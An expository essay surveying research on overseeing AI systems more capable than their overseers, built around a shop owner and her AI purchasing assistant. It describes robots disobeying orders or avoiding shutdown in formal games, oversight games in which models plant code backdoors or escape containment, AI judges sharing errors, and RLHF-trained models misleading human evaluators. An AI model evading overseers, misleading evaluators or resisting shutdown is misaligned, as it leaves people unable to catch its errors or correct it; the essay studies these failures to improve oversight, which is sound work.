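In all these calculations the AI's probabilities are correct, but a real AI's may not be. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that each change it proposes will benefit the owner, but only 70% do. She judges changes correctly 80% of the time, and each change is worth either $100 or −$100 to her. The assistant calculates that acting is worth $90 and asking $75, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth $40 and asking $50. Its overconfidence costs her an average of $10 per decision and also stops it from asking questions that might have exposed it.

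Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so making it as unsure as possible is not a good solution. An overconfident AI is hard to correct. Too much uncertainty leaves the AI achieving little, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when an AI has the wrong model of its principal. In the paper's setup, a person gives orders and sometimes makes mistakes, and a robot can either follow each order or work out what she probably wants and do that. With a correct model of her, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, it disobeys too often and may do worse than a robot that follows every order. If its model includes extra things she doesn't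 care about, it obeys more than it should but still does better than the robot that always obeys.

Suppose the owner learns of the potter's trouble and tells her assistant to go back to him. If the assistant considers only price and quality, and the potter is worse on both, it cannot explain the instruction and may treat it as a mistake. An assistant that also considers that she might value loyalty to local suppliers would obey, even if it had guessed that she didn't care much about it.

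Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. A robot that infers preferences by picking those that best explain the orders so far should almost always obey the first order it receives. If it would disobey at that stage, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. They conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models of people remain unreliable.

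One-round games also leave out the value of being able to correct the AI later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on the game of Garber and colleagues but penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, including disabling the off switch. The AI may then give up some immediate benefit so that its principal can still stop it later. Garber and colleagues also caution that their optimal strategies maximise a payoff that may not capture everything a person values, so a strategy that avoids shutdown could be optimal in the game and still be wrong for that person.

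These are good reasons to defer to the principal about what she wants, since she usually knows things about this that the AI does not. They are weaker reasons to defer about facts that the AI can check and she cannot, like the type of code in the file-deletion example. The decision about the potter needed both kinds of knowledge. The assistant knew that he was about to lose his largest order, and the owner knew that she would pay to prevent it.

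## Experiments that vary the capability gap between overseer and AI

Experimenters have to measure how well the principal judges, which can simply be stipulated in a formal model. They usually have overseers of different ability check AI systems of different ability on tasks where the experimenters know the right answer. The results bear on the detection rate and the number of errors the overseer misses, two quantities that people easily confuse.

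### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

Suppose the shop owner replaces her assistant twice, each time with a more capable one, and each assistant makes 1,000 decisions.

| Assistant | Errors | Share she catches | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Second | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Third | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |

The last column gives the number of undetected errors, which is errors × (1 − detection rate). The second assistant makes less than a third as many errors as the first, but the owner misses more of them. The third has by far the lowest detection rate and also the fewest undetected errors. Both replacements look like progress to the owner, because she catches 80 errors with the first assistant, 6 with the second and hardly any with the third. She cannot tell that the first replacement left her slightly worse off.

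An assistant that makes fewer than 20 errors per 1,000 decisions leaves her with fewer undetected errors than the first one did, even if she catches none. This assumes that she delegates the same amount of work and that all errors are equally harmful.

There is some evidence that honest errors become harder to catch as AI improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports experiments in which language models checked answers written by weaker and stronger models. The weak models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which helped the checkers reject their wrong answers. The strong models made fewer surface errors. If they overlooked a case early on, they reasoned consistently from the mistake, and the checkers were more likely to accept the result. A mistake about what someone wants can be hard to catch for the same reason. An assistant that wrongly believes its owner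 cares most about price can still write a coherent purchasing plan.

### Scoring overseers and AI on one scale

The most systematic attempt to relate oversight to the capability gap is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the overseer. They scored both sides with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two scores predicts who wins:

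overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's score − overseer's score)/400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives her 1/11, or 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one score for overseeing and another for playing the opponent. They plotted both against the model's general capability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a curve with up to three parts. The score would be low and flat for models too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line with general capability above some threshold, and go flat again once a model played as well as the game allows. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. For the oversight games, they fitted only as many parts as the data supported.

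| Game | The overseer's task | As general capability rises | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Both scores rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The judge's score rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Both scores rise, the AI's faster | 10.0% |
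| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story | The overseer's score rises, the AI's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

These figures differ from 9.1% because the plain formula assumes a 400-point gap in scores for the game itself, whereas the table uses a 400-point gap in general capability. How much of the general gap carries over to the game scores depends on where each side's line starts and how steeply it rises. In Debate, a more capable debater is no harder to judge, so almost none of the gap carries over. A judge who tosses a coin also succeeds half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is much less impressive than it looks beside the other figures.

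The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of two steps has a 60% chance of success, both succeed only 36% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance in each game, but they did not run such a chain. The models they tested spanned only 274 points of general capability, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations from the fitted lines. The strongest of those models was a version of GPT-4o, which newer systems have long since surpassed.

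Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raise another doubt about the Debate result in *Confirmation bias*. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers rather than weighed the arguments better.

All four games assume an opponent, so they do not measure honest mistakes. An honest assistant doesn't choose its errors to exploit the overseer's weaknesses, which should make those errors easier to catch. But the overseers in these games have been told to look for problems, while the shop owner has no particular reason to look. So neither 13.5% nor 10.0% is an estimate of the share of value-inference errors that a principal would notice.

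In Backdoor Code, the number of undetected working faults rose with model capability, while the overseer's detection rate for working faults held steady. More capable models succeeded more often because more of the faults they planted worked.

### Critics and debates

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work herself might ask a second AI to criticise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of language models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, another instance of the stronger model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Both debaters chose their own positions, so the experiment is closer to the case of an honest AI than most work on debate is.

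Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs. It raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, the share of which fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help in any pair.

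Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the condition they identify is plausible. It suggests that a critic could help the shop owner with her tax return, where it may know more than she does. But she is the better judge of whether she would rather pay more tax than worry about an audit, and a critic can at most raise the question.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main condition, each participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one instructed to defend the false claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When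 a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that chance could easily explain.

The improvement is real but modest, since people choosing between two answers were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so guessing again at random would probably have improved its score. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Among participants who had read a debate, those who were at least 85% confident chose correctly 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

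Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit for AI judges. When no false belief had been planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often (25.8% of the time) than a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

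Decomposition, another kind of help, splits work into parts that an overseer can check one at a time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds the best evidence for it in mathematics, where each step has its own answer, and notes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such steps. Recchia and colleagues tried a version on questions of law, medicine and language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke an answer into single facts, a program checked each fact by web search, and Claude then gave a verdict on the whole answer. This did no better than asking a model the question directly. An answer's conclusion can be wrong even if every fact in it is correct, just as every invoice in the shop can be accurate although the owner would have chosen a different supplier.

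None of these methods is yet known to protect ordinary users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Confirmation bias in human overseers

In most debate experiments the AI argues for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a real assistant is usually right and its user knows it. Recchia and colleagues wanted to find out how people check an AI they have good reason to trust.

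Their first study gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants made a guess, questioned a language model for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of every four.

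On their own, people were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model they reached 71%, which is lower than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. They trusted it less when it was wrong. The average shift in confidence would have taken an undecided person to 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% in a wrong one. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

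In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose errors are consistent with one another. *Variation in Verification* suggests that such errors become more common as models improve.

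The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

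The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the change to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in the answer may have taken this as support for its conclusion. Some of the effect could simply be due to real support online for plausible wrong answers.

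Freelancers with an accuracy of 74% may still have caught some errors. Someone who rejects 26% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would also score 74%. With the same habits and a model that is right 99% of the time, she would score 89% and would do better to accept everything. Checking can therefore stop being worthwhile for her long before the errors are gone, and if she stops, she will detect none of those that remain.

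Earlier work was more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could consult a language model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right after longer conversations. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which fits this explanation. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually beat either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

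These participants knew almost nothing relevant that the model didn't, whereas the shop owner knows her own wishes. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how she would judge the facts behind a decision, such as whether the tax relief is likely to be upheld in an audit, than to how she would judge the model's inferences about what she wants.

### When the checkers make the same mistakes

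Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, often several at once. This helps most if the checkers make different mistakes. To measure whether they do, one has to allow for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. A standard measure compares this with the observed overlap:

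similarity = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

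They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Other studies have similar findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and any capable model is likely to choose them.

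Using models from different suppliers doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one statistical measure, they provided as much information as about 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)).

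If three judges with 92% accuracy erred independently, their majority vote would be right 98.2% of the time, leaving 18 undetected errors per 1,000 decisions. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time, leaving 67. Hossain and colleagues do not identify why the judges' errors overlap. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the reference answers, which would cause several correct judges to be marked wrong on the same decision.

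Adding more judges to a panel helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found almost no benefit beyond the fifth. Adding weaker models can help because their errors differ from those of stronger models. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a group of six leading ones. This doubled the independent information, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three best models alone.

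If the shop owner asked three AI systems whether her assistant was right to switch suppliers, all three might assume that a shop owner wants lower costs. Their agreement would reassure her, even though it came from the same assumption.

### What proofs have that values lack

Mathematics offers an example of oversight in which the checker does not need to be as capable as the author. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain issues. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every proof, so a more capable author does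 not make an invalid step harder to catch.

Even here, checking has only partly kept pace. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that mathematicians still have to assess a proof's assumptions and significance. They also have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A value-inference error is the same kind of mistake, since the AI works toward something other than what the principal meant.

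*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes false claims that are easy to detect because they break a formal rule from those that take as much expertise to detect as it takes to produce the right answer. For claims about what a person wants, she has most of that expertise herself. Her verdict is the closest equivalent to a check in Lean, but unlike Lean's, it is reliable only if she understands what she is judging.

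Written rules can take over part of the job. A program could enforce "ask me before cutting any supplier's orders by more than half" however capable the assistant became, and that rule would have saved the potter. But the owner would have had to think of it first. A broader rule, such as "treat suppliers fairly", would need somebody to interpret it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same errors when they applied written criteria, so comparing their verdicts would not expose all the misreadings.

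A more promising approach is to separate the facts from the judgement. An accountant or another AI could check whether the shop is the potter's largest customer and whether he could survive without it. The owner could then decide in a minute whether saving money on bowls was worth the loss of his workshop. The hard part is choosing which facts to check, since she buys from dozens of suppliers and nobody has told the assistant or its checkers that this one matters.

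## Laboratory studies of people checking AI work

Choosing what to check is hard even when the task is small and its requirements are on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. For each task, participants read a brief and asked the agent for the code. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

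The researchers controlled the code that the agent first produced in each of six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from what a member owed.

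Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the automatic checks. But in 23 cases they took only general steps, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In five cases they tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect.

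In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In the billing task, this could be a test with a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero. In five of these cases, they didn't see what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and repaired it in 26, and they fixed two more by inspecting and editing the code. Participants therefore failed most often because they had not looked in the right place and so had no evidence to notice.

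Success also depended heavily on the defect.

| Task | What the code got wrong | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
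| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

When detection rates vary this much, the average rate underestimates the loss from repeated errors. An error that recurs until someone catches it causes an average total loss of *c*/*d*, where *c* is the loss from each occurrence and *d* is the chance of catching it each time. At the overall detection rate of 39%, that is about 2.5 times the loss from a single error. But if each of the six defects recurred separately, the average would be 4.1 times, and the class-times defect alone would account for half the total.

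### Confidence, skill and recent failures

Participants were usually confident even when they had missed or failed to fix a silent defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases (79%). Asking the shop owner whether she is sure about her assistant's work would therefore reveal little, though asking how carefully she checked it might reveal more. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't, but the rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

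The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the rates for those two groups are based on about a dozen defects each. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, and experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

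A larger study found no benefit from experience. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short programs, each with an assertion, a line of code stating a condition that the program's result must meet. A language model had written the assertions. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing, and their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 in both cases. The difference between the studies may be due to chance. Or skill may consist partly in knowing which test to run, which mattered more in the coding tasks, where participants could run the program.

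Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Many compared the assertion with the program's documentation clause by clause, which worked well when a clause was plainly missing. Explanations in ordinary language did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made participants less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

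Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 50% (12 of 24) of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 9.1% (1 of 11) when one correct task came in between. This fits what a regular AI user told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

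The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. There are two more reasons for caution. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39%, so a mere return to normal attention should give a rate near 39%. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues give an overall rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which implies 14 fixes, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%.

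If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for more capable AI, because a principal who rarely sees her assistant fail would have few reminders to look for the failures she can't see.

### Errors that training makes more convincing

In these studies the researchers chose the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier whether training on human approval produces errors that people find harder to catch, as the formal models predict. It compared small language models before and after RLHF, without instructing them to mislead anyone.

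In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

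For question answering, the researchers tried two scoring models as substitutes for human approval. They trained one specifically for the task, using people's judgements of similar answers, and a more general one using ratings from a public chatbot website. For programming, they rewarded code that passed each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

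| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific scoring | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general scoring | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but evaluators approved their work more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the increase in approvals. The later programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluator wrote.

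In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised serious criticisms of the question-answering results. They found that the code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring models did not see the passages at all. A model trained this way could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

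Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general scoring, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so this work does not show whether people would find the retrained model's remaining errors harder to catch. The version with task-specific scoring, which produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%, had the same faults, but they did not rerun it.

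Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten inputs, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. The reply has some merit, since a judge who never sees the passage is like a shop owner who never sees the potter's workshop. The experiment shows what can happen when such a judge trains a model that cannot do the task honestly. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the model can usually earn approval by being right. The programming result is more reliable. About 35% of those prompts were also cut short, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

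### Experts and planted errors

The evaluators in that experiment had a few minutes and did not form their own opinions first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) gave participants more time and had them judge the work themselves before checking the AI. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons for the same videos and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

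The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so they missed nearly half the errors even when the score was at the wrong end of the scale.

The experts might have done worse if the researchers had not removed every planted error that required knowledge from outside the video. A biology video contained an error that nobody had planted. It placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens earlier. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone. Their expertise was in teaching, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge this point.

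Noticing also led to few corrections. Experts revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Revision was optional, so they may just have been content with their original scores.

Suppose a principal with the same detection and false-alarm rates checks 1,000 of her AI's decisions. If 5% are wrong, she catches 22 of the 50 errors and objects to 95 correct decisions, so about one objection in five is justified. If the AI improves until only 1% are wrong, she catches about four of the ten errors and objects to 99 correct decisions, so fewer than one objection in 20 is justified. An honest AI that tracked how often her objections were justified could start dismissing them, including the few that would have corrected it.

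### Lay people and professionals

Medicine and law are good fields for measuring what expertise adds, because people without training already ask chatbots for advice in both. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten lay people and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The lay people rated every chatbot favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate and complete. For Gemini, lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. With so few raters, either pattern could be due to chance.

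In *But it sounded confident*, lay users largely agreed with accurate medical advice from a chatbot. Their response to inaccurate advice varied with the scenario, from strong scepticism to notable agreement. As with the programming defects, a single detection rate would hide this variation.

*Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers. The model's advice used more complex language, and participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Their preference doesn't show that they chose the worse advice, and professional advice is not always better. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), a human expert's advice on a consumer complaint scored below that of every AI model tested.

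*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) shows a clearer gap between appearance and substance. It tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised the models' style and language but gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions. The models had cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to unrelated points. A client could appreciate the style as well as an examiner could, but would have to look up each statute to find the errors.

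Knowing that a text came from an AI doesn't help much with finding its errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginners, advanced evaluators and experts all identified chatbot-written advice about medicines at least 98.6% of the time, but an investigator had to screen the answers separately for errors.

Professional knowledge does not always protect people from incorrect AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's advice. They resisted 92% of the incorrect recommendations that had no supporting citation, but only 35% of those that had one. They also adopted correct advice more often when it had a citation (77%, compared with 34% without). The advice with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain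 the whole difference. But physicians who rejected nearly all the errors without citations had the knowledge to doubt the AI, and many seem to have stopped using it once they saw a source.

Expertise may also matter before the model has produced an answer to check. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 people, language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources. The paper attributes this gap to the interaction between user and model. The models are now old, but their medical knowledge already far exceeded what users got from them.

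### Which way the laboratory biases the estimate

All the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* broke requirements that participants could read, so comparing the work with the brief clause by clause could in principle have exposed every one. That comparison would not have helped the potter, because the shop owner's instructions never mentioned him. A detection rate of 39% is almost certainly too high for an error like that.

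Laboratory rates probably underestimate detection, however, when the result is in plain view and the principal already has an opinion about it. Participants had a few minutes to learn somebody else's requirements, whereas the shop owner has known her own tastes for years. If the assistant ordered bowls in a colour she hates, she would see it as soon as she opened the box. Most errors that go undetected involve results that the principal doesn't see or has no opinion about yet.

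People in a laboratory also know that checking is the task. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that the automatic checks were incomplete, asked after every task how thoroughly they had checked, and planted defects in four of the six tasks. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the rate at which they caught silent defects rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may account for part of the rise, but one participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The shop owner never receives such results, so the 27.8% figure is the better guide to her situation. Even that is probably too high, because most of her assistant's decisions are fine and she has many other things to do.

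Low stakes, by contrast, make laboratory checkers look worse. One participant said the tasks didn't seem serious enough to deserve much effort, and people might look harder when their own money is at risk. The effect is probably limited, since a bonus did not stop Recchia and colleagues' freelancers from growing more confident in wrong answers. Time limits, especially the three minutes allowed in the question-answering task, also make laboratory checkers look worse. The shop owner could spend an afternoon on one decision, but she couldn't do that for every order.

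The choice of errors also affects the figures. The 39% detection rate covers only silent defects, meaning those that passed the automatic checks, and it would be considerably higher if visible failures were included. The teaching study excluded errors that needed outside knowledge, which had the opposite effect. Checkers in both studies also had the relevant material in front of them, whereas the owner could not have noticed the cooperative's ninety days to pay from a shortlist that left it out.

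A fairer test would have the agent violate preferences that participants hold but left out of their instructions. Researchers could interview people about their preferences, wait several weeks, then have an agent do a real errand for each person and get one of those preferences wrong. Participants would believe the study was about something else, such as how convenient the agent is. The interview could still bias the result, since a shop owner who has told a researcher how much she values her local suppliers is more likely to ask whether the agent kept them.

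## Comparisons of what users got with how satisfied they were

A shop owner who knows exactly what she wants can still be content with a choice that cost her money, because she doesn't see the options her assistant passed over. If it buys glasses from the second-best supplier, for example, they can still look good to her because she has nothing to compare them with.

### What an acceptable choice hides

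The loss from such a choice is its opportunity cost:

loss = value of the best available option − value of the option chosen

Suppose the owner paid $4,000 on delivery for her glasses. The cooperative that the assistant left off the shortlist would have charged $4,200 for equally good glasses and given her ninety days to pay. The delay would have been worth $500 to her, because without it she had to borrow. Her loss is $300, which is the $500 value of the delay minus the $200 difference in price.

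To calculate this loss, someone has to know that the cooperative existed, that it would have taken her order, and what ninety days are worth to her. The assistant knows about the cooperative, and she knows what the delay is worth. An accountant who compared the two quotes might credit the assistant with saving her $200. Someone would discover the loss only by combining what she knows with what the assistant knows, and she is satisfied with the glasses, so nobody has a reason to do that.

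The definition also needs to limit which options count as available. An even better supplier may exist abroad, but if finding it takes three weeks, its value is reduced to account for the search. Otherwise almost every choice would count as a loss.

A more capable assistant can make its principal happier even as she loses more from its misunderstanding of what she wants. Suppose she could find a deal worth $100 to her on her own. A weak assistant finds one worth $110, but would have found one worth $115 if it had understood her. A stronger assistant searches thousands of suppliers and finds one worth $140, but would have found one worth $190 if it had understood her. She is right to prefer the stronger assistant, which leaves her $30 better off, but the loss she can't see has grown from $5 to $50. Losses don't have to grow like this, but if they do, she can't tell from how satisfied she is.

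### Project Deal

A researcher can measure an opportunity cost directly only by knowing what the same person would have got from a different choice. *Project Deal* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came unusually close to this. In December 2025 the company set up a market in used goods for 69 employees of its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. AI agents then spent a week writing listings, haggling and closing deals without consulting anyone.

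Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them in 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey before they learned which market was real or how the markets differed.

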